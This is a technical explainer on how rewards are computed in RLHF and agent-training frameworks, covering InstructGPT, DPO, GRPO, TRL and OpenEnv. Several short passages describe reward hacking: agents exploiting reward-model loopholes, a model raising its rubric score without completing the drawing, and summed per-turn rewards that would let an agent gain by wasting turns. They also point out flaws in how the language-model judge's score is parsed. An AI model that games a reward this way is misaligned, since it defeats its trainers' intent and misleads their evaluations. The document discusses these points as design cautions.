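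On simpler tasks, the gap between scripted and human labels can be small. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported average scores across seven datasets of 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels. The score on one walking task fell from 108.1 to 90.8, but the scores for opening a door and opening a drawer hardly changed, probably because human labels match the reward function on what counts as an open door.

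### Preference-based control in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods still relabel stored rewards, but PEBBLE's scores are no longer the best. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) starts from a rough reward, which a programmer or a language model might write, and uses preferences to learn only a correction to it. The buffer stores the rough reward separately, and the program relabels the total after each session. With scripted labels and ten runs per task, the method clearly outperformed PEBBLE on Meta-World and on walking tasks. *PRIMT* (2025) also relabels PEBBLE's buffer but gets its feedback from foundation models (large general-purpose models) instead of people.

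PEBBLE also performs poorly with a hostile teacher. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) tested it on a door-opening task with four simulated experts, one of which systematically gave misleading answers. PEBBLE's success rate dropped sharply, while that of a method that learns how much to trust each expert stayed high.

Scripted teachers remain common. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) takes its label noise from B-Pref and alters 16% or 28% of the answers. *LEMUR* (2026) used two of its own researchers as human teachers, and each gave 200 labels in under 30 minutes. One wanted a simulated cheetah to run fast and the other wanted it to move calmly. The system learned a policy for each preference and a compromise between them. Because the teachers knew the method, the experiment shows that the method can work with human labels, but not how well other people could use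 it.

*PrefMoE* (2026) avoids outdated rewards by learning offline, from a fixed set of recorded transitions. It trains a reward model on human preferences and uses it to label every transition once, before training the policy. However, the teacher can't correct a loophole that the policy discovers later.

An offline algorithm can sometimes score well on recorded data even when the rewards are wrong. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore tests each dataset with rewards that are all zero, random or reversed in sign. If a policy trained on these rewards still performs well, scores on that dataset can't show whether the reward model has learned anything from the labels.

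## Language-model RLHF: a reward that depends on the model being trained

In PEBBLE, stored rewards go out of date because the reward model changes. In language-model RLHF, developers often keep the reward model fixed while the policy trains, but the same answer can still receive different rewards at different times. The usual reward includes a penalty for how far the policy has moved from its starting point, so the reward changes whenever the policy's weights do.

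The standard example is InstructGPT, a family of instruction-following models that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairwise labels. OpenAI trained a reward model on these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. It then trained the language model with PPO on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's output as the score for each answer.

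InstructGPT's labelers compared whole answers, and its reward model scores whole answers. Unlike Christiano and colleagues' reward model, it therefore doesn't have to divide a score among transitions. The labels are still noisy, since the labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

### A whole answer or one token at a time

InstructGPT's developers call the environment for the last stage a "bandit environment", after the one-armed bandit, a slot machine that gives one payout per pull. It presents a random prompt, receives an answer, returns the reward and ends the episode. As a Gymnasium class, with the declarations of the action and observation spaces left out, it would look roughly like this:

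```python
class AnswerEnv(gym.Env):
    def reset(self, seed=None, options=None):
        super().reset(seed=seed)
        self.text = self.np_random.choice(prompts)
        return self.text, {}

    def step(self, answer):
        self.text += answer
        return self.text, reward_model(self.text), True, False, {}
```

Here the whole answer is one action. But a language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it chooses each token in the light of the earlier ones. We can therefore also treat each token as an action, and step() becomes:

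```python
    def step(self, token):
        self.text += token
        terminated = token == END_OF_TEXT
        reward = reward_model(self.text) if terminated else 0.0
        return self.text, reward, terminated, False, {}
```

Every token gets a reward of 0 except the last, which gets the score for the whole answer, much as only the winning move gets 1 in the chess example. InstructGPT mixes the two readings, because its environment treats a whole answer as one action but its penalty applies to each token. PPO implementations usually follow the second, per-token reading. In NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, for example, the value function estimates V(s) at every token.

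Both versions of step() do little more than append the new text to the old, which the training code can do without an environment. CartPole, by contrast, has to simulate a cart and a pole. In practice, the model writes a batch of complete answers and the program then scores them. Unlike the car in Mountain Car, an answer stays the same however long a reward model or a person takes to judge it.

The zero point of the reward also matters less than it did for CartPole. InstructGPT's developers shifted the reward model's output so that the teachers' own answers scored 0 on average. Since each answer gets one score however long it is, a shift of c adds c to every episode's total and leaves the best policy unchanged. (This assumes no discounting. At γ = 0.99, a score at the end of a 200-token answer would count for about 14% of its value at the first token, so positive scores would favour short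 answers.)

### The penalty for moving away

Ibarz and colleagues found that agents trained on a frozen reward model can exploit its loopholes. InstructGPT ran a similar risk, because most of its labels compared answers from models that had not yet trained on the learned reward. Its developers therefore penalised the model for moving away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. The reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

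score(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained writes y, π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the trained model's own answers, the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The average can't be negative, although the log-ratio of a single answer can.

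The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-ratio is the sum of the tokens' log-ratios. The training code can therefore charge each token for its own part of the penalty and add the score at the last token. Suppose the model answers a question with the three tokens "A blue whale", the score is 1.2 and β is 0.1. (We ignore the marker that ends the answer.)

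| | "A" | "blue" | "whale" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model's probability ÷ reference model's | 1.65 | 0.82 | 2.72 |
| Log-ratio | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| −β × log-ratio | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Reward | −0.05 | 0.02 | 1.10 |

The rewards add up to 1.07, which is the score of 1.2 minus a penalty of 0.1 × 1.3. The second token gets a small bonus because the trained model gave it a lower probability than the reference model did.

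An environment that receives only the answer can't compute these rewards. It would also need each token's probability under the model's current weights, and step() has no argument for that. If the next update raises the log-ratio of "whale" from 1.0 to 1.5, the reward for that token falls from 1.10 to 1.05, even though the answer, the score and the reference model haven't changed. A programmer could put a copy of the model being trained inside the environment, but would have to replace it after every update, and the environment would be recomputing probabilities that the training code already has.

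COACH's feedback also depended on the policy, but through a person's impression of how well the agent had been doing. Here the dependence is exact and deliberate. It also does less harm than one might expect. The average reward that the training code tries to increase is the sum, over all possible answers, of

π(y) · [score(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

A small change in the weights affects this sum in two ways, since it changes how likely each answer is and also what each answer earns. The second effect contributes

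−β · Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y) = −β · Σ ∇π(y) = −β · ∇ Σ π(y) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. So the training code can treat the rewards as fixed numbers while it computes an update, as a standard algorithm does anyway, and calculate new ones for the next batch. The argument requires that the current model wrote the answers.

InstructGPT's full objective has another part that doesn't fit into a reward. PPO made the model worse at some standard language tasks, so the developers mixed in updates that raise the probability of text from the original training data. The model didn't write that text, so there is no action to reward.

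The teachers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in about 85% of comparisons. That figure reflects all stages of training combined, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) used the penalised reward to derive a method, DPO, that needs no reward call. For any scoring rule, the policy that maximises the average penalised reward gives each answer a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(score / β). Solving this formula for the score gives β times the log-ratio between that policy and the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two answers to the same prompt. DPO therefore uses β times the trained model's log-ratio in place of the score, and fits the language model directly to the labels. Suppose β is 0.1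 and the log-ratio is 1.3 for the answer the teacher preferred and −0.7 for the other. The difference in scores is 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.2, so the model gives the teacher's choice a probability of about 0.55, and the update increases the difference. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the language model doesn't have to write any answers during training. The drawback is that a fixed set of labels may compare answers that the model would no longer write.

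### Scores that depend on other answers

So far the score, before the penalty, has depended only on the prompt and the answer. With a pairwise judge, it also depends on a second answer. A judge is a language model that scores another model's behaviour, and a pairwise judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. If the better answer scores 1 and the other 0, a mediocre answer scores 1 against a bad answer and 0 against a good one. step() therefore can't return a reward for the first answer until the second is available.

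A designer can restore the usual interface by comparing every answer with a fixed reference answer, which then becomes part of the reward rule. But once nearly all the model's answers beat their reference answers and earn 1, the reward no longer distinguishes between them.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that is now widely used for language models, also compares answers, but at a different point in the calculation. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and a reward model or function gives each answer a reward r of its own. The training code then computes the answer's advantage as

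(r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the first of four answers is correct.

| Rewards of the four answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

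The first answer's reward is 1 in every row, and an ordinary environment could return it. Only the advantage depends on the other answers, and the training code already computes advantages. GRPO is therefore compatible with the step() interface, unlike a pairwise judge. It uses the group's average reward in place of PPO's learned estimate of V(s), so it doesn't need to train a value network.

Subtracting the mean also removes the zero-point problem, because adding 100 to every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. This suits a reward model trained on comparisons.

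Dividing by the standard deviation is more contentious. The standard deviation is small when nearly all the answers to a prompt succeed or nearly all fail, so dividing by it gives those prompts extra weight. Hugging Face cites research finding that this may bias training by question difficulty, and lets users turn the division off. Another option is to take the standard deviation over the whole batch, so that an answer's advantage also depends on answers to other prompts.

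In the last row of the table, the model learns nothing from the group because all the answers did equally well. Partial credit would produce fewer such ties, but it isn't always better. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes experiments with Wordle and Sudoku in which rewards of 1 for success and 0 otherwise gave a cleaner training signal than partial credit.

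GRPO also treats the KL penalty differently. It puts the penalty in the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and not in the reward. For a token with log-ratio ℓ, the penalty is β times

exp(−ℓ) + ℓ − 1

which gives about 0.11, 0.02 and 0.37 for the three tokens of "A blue whale", before multiplying by β. Unlike the plain log-ratio, this expression is never negative. With the penalty in the loss, the reward again depends only on the text. Hugging Face's implementation goes further and sets β to 0 by default, because several recent studies found that GRPO doesn't need the penalty.

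### Reward functions in TRL

The GRPO implementation described above belongs to TRL (Transformers Reinforcement Learning), an open-source library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and tools. TRL's interface has changed a good deal. In version 0.11, which Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documents, the user wrote the training loop. With the conversion between text and tokens left out, it looked roughly like this:

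```python
answers = ppo_trainer.generate(prompts)
scores = [reward_model(p + a) for p, a in zip(prompts, answers)]
stats = ppo_trainer.step(prompts, answers, scores)
```

Unlike Gym's step(), this one took the scores as an argument, updated the model and returned training statistics. The scores could come from a rule, a reward model or a person, and the program could wait for them as long as necessary before calling step(). A separate method, compute_rewards, combined the scores with the log-probabilities from both models to produce a reward for each token, as in the "blue whale" table. By default, β started at 0.2, and the program adjusted it during training to keep the KL divergence near a target of 6.

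TRL still has a PPOTrainer class, but it is now in the library's experimental part, where interfaces are not guaranteed to be stable. GRPO and DPO are in the stable part. The newer edition of Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* lists a reward model and a reference model among the class's constructor arguments. The reward model must be a pretrained network, so the documented interface offers no direct way to pass in a person's scores. The version 1.12 examples in Hugging Face's *Examples* still use this class for PPO.

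The documentation also recommends a PPOTrainer setting that subtracts a fixed penalty from the score of any answer without an end marker, such as one cut off by the length limit. In Gymnasium's terms, an answer cut off this way is truncated, not terminated. The penalty makes sense if an unfinished answer is itself a failure, whereas a robot stopped by a time limit may have been doing well.

With GRPOTrainer, the user passes the training code a reward function:

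```python
def reward_func(prompts, completions, **kwargs):
    return [score(p, c) for p, c in zip(prompts, completions)]

trainer = GRPOTrainer(
    model="Qwen/Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct",
    reward_funcs=reward_func,
    train_dataset=dataset,
)
trainer.train()
```

This code has no environment. The dataset supplies the prompts, the model writes the completions, and a reward function returns one number for each completion. A reward function is still used when the model acts in a multi-turn environment, but there it reads a number that the environment stored during the episode.

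A reward function can do several things that step() can't. It receives lists of answers, so it can compare them in one call, as a pairwise judge must. It also receives information about the state of training, so a programmer can make the reward stricter as training goes on. And it can return None when a reward doesn't apply to an answer, for example when a function that checks code receives a maths problem. The training code then leaves that reward out of the total.

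However, None means the reward doesn't apply, not that it will arrive later. If a reward function queries a slow remote service, TRL can run it alongside others, but the update still waits for all of them to finish. A user could have a person score the answers inside the function, but training would stop until that person finished the batch.

Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) explains why the library imposes so little structure on rewards. A learned reward model seemed essential with PPO, but DPO made it optional, and GRPO often uses rewards from programs that check a mathematical answer or run code. An interface built around the original kind of reward model would have become obsolete twice. TRL's developers once added a common interface for judges, but it "was never really used" because it didn't match how people evaluated their models.

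### Training on answers from an older model

In Christiano and colleagues' system, the agent learned from fresh experience, but the labels arrived late. Training large language models often has the opposite problem. A reward model can score an answer soon after the language model finishes it, but the language model may have changed by the time the training code uses that answer.

The cause is the time it takes to write answers. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) describes an example training step that needs 512 answers, eight for each of 64 prompts. If each answer has 2,000 tokens, a model with 7 billion parameters needs about three minutes to write them all on one H100 graphics processor (GPU). If each has 32,000 tokens, as in long chains of reasoning, a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 3.7 hours. In a synchronous system, which writes, scores and trains in turn,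 the processors reserved for training sit idle while the model writes. The step must also wait for the slowest answer, because GRPO can't compute an advantage until the whole group has rewards.

An asynchronous system generates answers and trains the model at the same time, on separate processors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the processors that generate answers "actors" and those that update the model "learners". The actors put finished answers in a buffer for the learners, which periodically send back new weights. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that scoring may also use an older copy of a model while training continues.

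*DORA* (2026) defines the lag as the number of versions between the model that wrote an answer and the model that trains on it, and limits it to K. If version 40 wrote an answer and version 43 trains on it, the lag is 3, which is acceptable when K is 4. Libraries differ widely in how much lag they allow. Of the 16 that Hugging Face surveyed, some generate at most one batch of answers ahead of training, and others generate continuously and limit the lag only by checking version numbers.

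In the "blue whale" example, the score of 1.2 stays valid as long as the reward model is fixed. The penalty goes out of date because it depends on the model being trained. The training code could recalculate the penalty, as PEBBLE recalculates its stored rewards, but the answers would still come from the old model. The batch would therefore contain too many answers that the current model would rarely write and too few that it would write often.

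The usual correction is importance sampling, which weights each answer by the current model's probability for it divided by the old model's. If the old model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.3, the weight is 1.5. NVIDIA's *Train with Async GRPO* marks this correction as "required for convergence", even though its example allows a lag of only one step. Very large weights can destabilise training, so programs often cap them or leave out the answers that have them.

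Even a synchronous system may need correction. TRL can generate answers with vLLM, which is built for speed, and train the model with different software. Given the same weights, the two can compute slightly different probabilities because of rounding and hardware-specific optimisations. Hugging Face says this mismatch has destabilised training, and TRL corrects for it by default when using vLLM.

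*GAC* (2026) measured how a longer lag between writing an answer and training on it affects performance on seven reasoning benchmarks. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 53.8% when trained synchronously. With a lag of 16, existing methods for learning from old answers brought the same model to 4 to 5 percentage points below that, while GAC's own method reached 53.7%. Ordinary GRPO got steadily worse as the lag increased, and its training collapsed at 32. The benchmarks don't measure how well a model satisfies people, and scoring the answers takes up only part of the lag.

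Still, the result suggests why people seldom score answers directly during training. If the model changes every two minutes and a person takes an hour to return a score, the answer is 30 versions old by then, close to the lag at which ordinary GRPO collapsed. A reward model avoids this delay.

TRL has also begun to support this kind of training. Its GRPOTrainer was still synchronous in March 2026, but by version 1.12 the library also had an experimental AsyncGRPOTrainer. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the max_staleness setting makes the training code discard answers generated too many model updates ago.

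Discarding old answers can distort what the model learns. Hard problems tend to need long answers, which take longer to write and so build up more lag. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that rejecting answers purely by age may remove too many hard problems. It separates the lag that builds up while the model writes an answer from the lag that builds up while the finished answer waits in the buffer. Suppose version 10 of the model starts an answer, version 13 is current when the answer is finished, and version 15 trains on it. The writing lag is then 3 and the waiting lag is 2. The paper's method, PACE, counts the waiting lag in full but weights the writing lag by how far the model has drifted on the text already written. A long answer to a hard problem can then stay in the training data if the current model would still write it in much the same way.

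## OpenEnv and other agent frameworks: where the judge is placed

An agent that uses tools needs an environment, while a language model that only writes answers hardly needs one. To fix a bug, for example, an agent opens a file, edits it and runs the tests, and what it reads next depends on the file's contents and the test results. Some program has to carry out these commands, preferably in a sandbox, an isolated system where a bad command can do no lasting damage. Like CartPole, that program keeps a state, accepts actions and returns observations.

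In *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025), Hugging Face introduced OpenEnv, an open-source library for such environments that it was launching with Meta. Its basic calls are again reset() and step(). In the readme, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *OpenEnv*, the developers thank the Farama Foundation because Gymnasium "heavily inspired" their interface.

In Calendar Gym, an OpenEnv environment built by the company Turing, an agent schedules meetings but sees only part of other people's calendars. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), the agent succeeded about 90% of the time when the task named the exact calendar identifiers, and about 40% when the same task described them in ordinary language. To close that gap, a model has to practise looking up identifiers in a system that answers its queries.

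Designers of these frameworks disagree about where to compute the reward. The evidence is often inside the sandbox, so only a program with access to the sandbox can check whether the tests pass or the meeting is in the calendar. But it can make sense to compute the reward elsewhere, because a judge may need its own processors, some judges have to compare several attempts, and researchers like to change the reward without rebuilding the environment.

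### Six frameworks and four patterns

In *The ultimate guide to RL environments*, Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues (2026) built the same toy environment in six frameworks and sorted the frameworks' ways of handling reward into four patterns.

| Pattern | Frameworks | Who scores, and when |
|---|---|---|
| External reward | SkyRL Gym, GEM | A function that the user writes, without scoring tools from the framework |
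| Reward in every tool response | Open Reward Standard (ORS) | The environment's server, after each tool call |
| Verify call | NeMo Gym | The server, when the training code calls /verify after the episode |
| Rubric in the environment | OpenEnv, Verifiers | An object that holds the scoring rules |

All seven authors worked at Hugging Face, which develops TRL and helped start OpenEnv, and two of them are OpenEnv maintainers. But they conclude that a programmer can build the same environment in any of the six, and that the choice is mostly a matter of convenience. Their benchmark measures how many sessions a server can handle, so we can't tell from it which pattern helps agents learn best.

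The label "external" fits SkyRL Gym and GEM poorly. Kolavi and colleagues describe an environment that returns only text, which a function in the training script then scores. But they also write that in both frameworks the reward is whatever the programmer returns from step(), and that GEM's step() returns the same five values as Gymnasium's. By that description, the reward comes from the environment, as it does in CartPole, whose author also wrote the reward rule by hand.

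ORS, from General Reasoning, follows the first assumption most strictly. Each tool call returns output, a reward and a "finished" flag, so every reward arrives with the action it judges. Hugging Face's *OpenReward Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes ORS as a protocol through which an environment exposes its rewards, tasks and tools. This works well if each call can be right or wrong by itself, but it is awkward for the bug, because nobody can tell whether opening a particular file was a good move until the tests have run.

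In NVIDIA's NeMo Gym, the agent finishes the episode, and a separate call then scores all of it. NVIDIA's *Mastering Agentic Techniques* likewise recommends trajectory-level rewards for agents that fail in long workflows. NVIDIA defines a verifier broadly, as code that may draw on tests, simulators, reward models, a language-model judge or human preference labels. It trained its Nemotron 3 Super model with 21 such verifiers on about 1.2 million episodes.

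Like OpenEnv, Prime Intellect's Verifiers library has an object called a rubric, but the two rubrics don't necessarily run at the same time. Verifiers' *OpenEnvEnv* documents a class that runs OpenEnv environments inside Verifiers, which by default sums the rewards from all the steps. That sum is available only after the episode ends, so this rubric resembles NeMo Gym's verify call more than a reward inside step().

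The frameworks also differ in where the environment runs. OpenEnv, ORS and NeMo Gym run it as a server, often on another machine, while Verifiers, SkyRL Gym and GEM run it in the same process as the training code. Kolavi and colleagues left out Atropos, which departs further from Gym. Its environments run the language model themselves and send scored episodes to the training code, so the training code never has to call step().

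### From step() to the rubric

In OpenEnv, the author of an environment passes a rubric to its constructor and calls it from step(). For the bug-fixing task, with the details of the sandbox left out, this looks roughly as follows:

```python
class BugFixEnv(Environment):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__(rubric=build_rubric())

    def reset(self, **kwargs):
        self._reset_rubric()
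        return start_sandbox()

    def step(self, action, **kwargs):
        obs = run_in_sandbox(action)
        obs.reward = self._apply_rubric(action, obs)
        return obs
```

The sandbox runs the agent's command and produces an observation. The helper _apply_rubric() passes the action and the observation to the rubric, whose forward() method returns a number. The environment stores this number in observation.reward. The server then sends it to OpenEnv's client, which runs beside the training code, and it appears there as result.reward.

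The rubric receives more information than Gymnasium's RewardWrapper but less than the formula R(s, a, s′), because its inputs don't include the environment's hidden state. If the score depends on something the agent must not see, such as a reference solution, the programmer has to pass it to the rubric separately.

Meta modelled the Rubric class on nn.Module, PyTorch's building block for neural networks, so a rubric can contain other rubrics as a network contains layers. Hugging Face's *Rubrics* builds a rubric for code from three parts. The first two set the reward to 0 if the code doesn't compile or if fewer than half of the tests pass. The third is a weighted sum, with 70% for the share of tests passed and 30% for style. If two of three tests pass and the style is perfect, the reward is 0.7 × 0.667 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.77. If only one of the three passes, the reward is 0 regardless of style.

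The result is one number, as step() requires, but the rubric also stores the latest score of each part. A researcher who sees a low reward can check whether the tests or the style caused it. According to Hugging Face, before rubrics, each environment had its own reward code and there was no consistent way to find this out.

### A judge behind the rubric

Tests can't tell whether an explanation is clear. As Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, explains, researchers handle such tasks by breaking good behaviour into written criteria and having a language model assess them. (They call the list of criteria a "rubric", whereas in OpenEnv the word means the code that computes the score.)

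OpenEnv has a ready-made rubric called LLMJudge. It inserts the agent's action and the observation into a prompt, sends the prompt to a language model, and extracts the first number from the reply. The model can be a commercial one, such as OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, or an open-weight model running on the user's own machine.

Hugging Face's *Concepts* describes OpenEnv's rewards as "computed inside the environment, not by external code". With LLMJudge, the environment calls the judge and extracts the number from its response, but the judge itself may run in another company's data centre. "Inside" therefore means that the environment's author chooses the judge and writes its prompt, and that the training code receives only the result.

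The extraction step can erase differences between the judge's ratings. Hugging Face's tutorial asks the judge to rate clarity from 0 to 10 and sets normalize=True. In Meta's source code, this option reduces every value above 1 to 1 instead of dividing by 10, so a rating of 7 becomes 1, not 0.7. If four explanations get ratings of 3, 5, 7 and 9, all four receive a reward of 1, GRPO gives each an advantage of 0, and the model learns nothing from the ratings. A programmer can avoid this by asking the judge for ratings between 0 and 1.

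If the reply contains no number, LLMJudge returns 0 by default, which is also the score for a terrible answer. It can also misread a wordy reply. From "On a scale of 0 to 10, this is a 7", the code extracts the 0.

### Reading the reward in TRL

The training code still has to collect the reward. In TRL, the user wraps the OpenEnv client in a small class whose methods become the model's tools:

```python
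class BugFixTools:
    def __init__(self):
        self.client = BugFixClient(base_url=URL)

    def reset(self, **kwargs):
        self.reward = 0.0
        return self.client.reset().observation.text

    def run(self, command: str) -> str:
        """Run a command in the sandbox.

        Args:
            command: The command to run.
        """
        result = self.client.step(Command(command))
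        self.reward = result.reward
        return result.observation.text

def reward_func(environments, **kwargs):
    return [env.reward for env in environments]
```

When the model calls the tool run(), the wrapper calls step(), saves the reward and returns only the text. After the episode, TRL calls a second reward function, reward_func, which reads the saved number and computes nothing itself. The reward therefore passes from the rubric to the observation, across a network to the wrapper, and then through reward_func.

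In TRL's example code, each call to run() overwrites the saved reward, so only the last one counts. Verifiers adds the rewards up by default. If the rubric scores every turn and an episode earns 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, TRL's example would train on 0.9 and Verifiers on 1.9. With the sum, an agent could gain 5 points by wasting ten more turns at 0.5 each before it submits, which is Knox and Stone's problem of positive circuits. The environment's author can't rule this out alone, because the total depends on the library that runs the environment.

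The wrapper can also change the reward. In Hugging Face's Wordle example, the wrapper saves a reward of 0 if it finds the message "You attempted an invalid move", regardless of what the environment returned. This correction is sensible, but it means that code outside the environment decides part of the reward.

### Scoring a three-turn episode

Many tasks have no meaningful score until the end. Hugging Face lists a design document for this case, RFC (request for comments) 004, titled "Add delayed rewards support for trajectory-based scoring". The resulting class, TrajectoryRubric, stores every action and observation, returns 0 until the episode is done, and then scores the whole episode.

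A subclass also divides the score among the earlier steps. If the episode has T steps, numbered from 0, and the final score is R, step t receives

r_t = γ^(T − 1 − t) · R

Suppose the agent fixes the bug in three turns, the final score is 1 and γ is 0.9.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Read the file | Edit the file | Submit |
| Episode done | no | no | yes |
| Reward from step() | 0 | 0 | 1 |
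| Calculation afterwards | 0.9² × 1 | 0.9 × 1 | 1 |
| Reward from compute_step_rewards() | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The last row comes from a second reward channel outside step(), a method called compute_step_rewards() that the training code can call after the episode. Here, the program uses the episode's outcome to change the reward for reading the file from the 0 that step() returned to 0.81. Gymnasium has no way to make this revision.

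Training code can use the second channel directly only if it runs in the same process as the rubric, where it can call the method. The rubric runs on the server, and Hugging Face's *Core API* lists reset, step, state and close as the messages a client can send. A client can't use any of these to request per-step rewards. For training code on another machine, the environment's author would have to send the rewards some other way, for example in the metadata of the last observation. TRL's recipe doesn't need them, because GRPO uses one reward per episode.

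The numbers are also easy to misuse. They are already returns, meaning discounted totals of future reward. A standard algorithm with γ = 0.9 would compute 0.81, 0.9 and 1 itself from the original rewards of 0, 0 and 1. Hugging Face suggests feeding the per-step rewards into "advantage estimation, return-to-go, or whatever your optimizer expects". If the algorithm treats them as ordinary rewards and adds them up with the same discount, the first turn gets

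0.81 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.43

The total for a successful episode of T turns becomes T · γ^(T − 1). At γ = 0.9, this rises from 1 for a single turn to about 3.87 for nine or ten turns, then falls. An agent that could fix the bug in three turns would therefore get a higher total by taking nine. With the original rewards, the total is γ^(T − 1), so the fastest fix is best. The safe choice is to use the per-step rewards directly as returns, or to leave the discounting to the algorithm.

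In OpenEnv's source code, the trajectory rubric scores the episode when step() returns the final reward, and compute_step_rewards() scores it again. This makes no difference for a chess result, which is the same both times. But a language-model judge would have to read the episode twice, and might score it 1 the first time and 0.8 the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards for a three-step episode would then be 0.648, 0.72 and 0.8, although step() had already returned 1. Saving the first score and reusing it would prevent this.

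The reward also depends on how the episode ends. OpenEnv has a single "done" flag, as early Gym did, and the trajectory rubric computes a score only when this flag is true. But TRL also ends an episode when the conversation reaches its token limit. If that happens before the agent submits, the environment never sets the flag, the rubric never scores the episode, and reward_func reads the 0 from the last step. A truncated attempt therefore gets the same reward as a failed one, even if the agent had fixed the bug and was about to submit.

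OpenEnv could distinguish a reward that hasn't been given yet from a reward of zero, because it allows an observation's reward to be None, which Gymnasium's step() signature does not. By default, though, the trajectory rubric returns 0.0 for unfinished episodes. None also doesn't indicate when the real reward will arrive. For a person to score the episode an hour later, the environment would need a custom compute_step_rewards() that waits for the score, and the program would have to call it before reset() clears the stored episode.

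### Why put the scorer in the environment?

The main advantage of shipping the reward check with the task is reuse. Whether a meeting is in the right calendar depends on the calendar task, not on the learning algorithm, so users of TRL, SkyRL and other libraries can train on the same environment without rewriting its reward. Kolavi and colleagues counted more than 4,000 community-made environments on Hugging Face's hosting service alone.

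Placing the scorer on a server also isolates it from the training code. The two can use conflicting versions of the same package, and a crash in the scorer doesn't stop training. The judge's access keys can stay on the server. In-process frameworks lack some of this isolation, even those that use rubrics, such as Verifiers. But the server doesn't by itself isolate the scorer from the agent, because the agent's commands also run on the server side.

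Hugging Face also recommends using one rubric for both training and evaluation, as "one source of truth". This avoids the common problem of training a model on one definition of success and testing it on another. But any loophole in the rubric will also be in the evaluation. Ibarz and colleagues caught their agents exploiting loopholes by comparing the predicted reward with the game score, which they could not have done with a single score.

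PyTorchKR's *OpenEnv, AAIF 프로젝트로 합류* (2026) summarises an experiment by OpenEnv's maintainers which shows that this can happen with a simple rule as well as with a judge. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to draw a pelican and a bicycle as an SVG image (a picture written in code). The model raised its score for the structure of the bicycle but never managed to draw the bird, and somebody had to look at the pictures to find that out. So a shared rubric is useful for tracking progress, but it needs an independent check, preferably by a person or a judge that played no part in training.

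### What it costs to wait for a judge

A judge inside step() makes the agent wait for a score. Kolavi and colleagues describe a GRPO batch that needs 512 environments at once. If every episode takes ten turns and the judge scores each turn, one training step requires 5,120 judge calls. At two seconds per call, each episode spends 20 seconds waiting. If the judge scores only the finished episode, the training step requires 512 calls and each episode waits two seconds, though a longer text may take longer to judge.

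The servers themselves are less of a problem. In the benchmark Kolavi and colleagues report, one machine with eight processor cores handled 2,048 sessions and two larger machines handled 16,384. They found that creating sandboxes and running tools usually took most of the time. A judge adds another slow service.

OpenEnv can run several judges at once and put quick checks before them. If the code doesn't compile, the rubric returns 0 without calling the judge. This avoids the most judge calls early in training, when most attempts fail, and fewer as the agent improves.

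A rubric in the environment has access only to its own episode. Unlike TRL's reward functions, it can't run a pairwise judge, because the second attempt belongs to another session. A practical compromise is to have the environment check facts, such as test results, and have the training code compare attempts.

OpenEnv's developers have moved towards such a division. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (June 2026) calls OpenEnv "a protocol layer, not a reward framework" and says that rubrics and reward definitions belong in specialised libraries. The developers plan another design document, RFC 007, for external rewards. Hugging Face's *Release Notes* say more softly that rewards "can continue to live" in those libraries. This position is in tension with the rule in *Concepts* that external code does not compute the reward, so for now OpenEnv's users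 can find official support for both designs.

Hugging Face took over hosting OpenEnv's code in June 2026. PyTorchKR reports that in October OpenEnv joined the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation and its code moved to its own repository. Hugging Face still develops TRL, so the environment and the training code no longer share a host, which gives the developers another reason to keep the interface between them stable.

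### When the judge changes

Gymnasium's convention is to give an environment a new version number whenever its behaviour changes. A hand-written reward rule changes only when somebody edits it, and the author can update the version number at the same time. But a judge can change without any edit to the environment, because the company that runs it may update the model behind the same name, or a user may point the rubric at another model. The environment's reward rule would then change while its name and version stayed the same.

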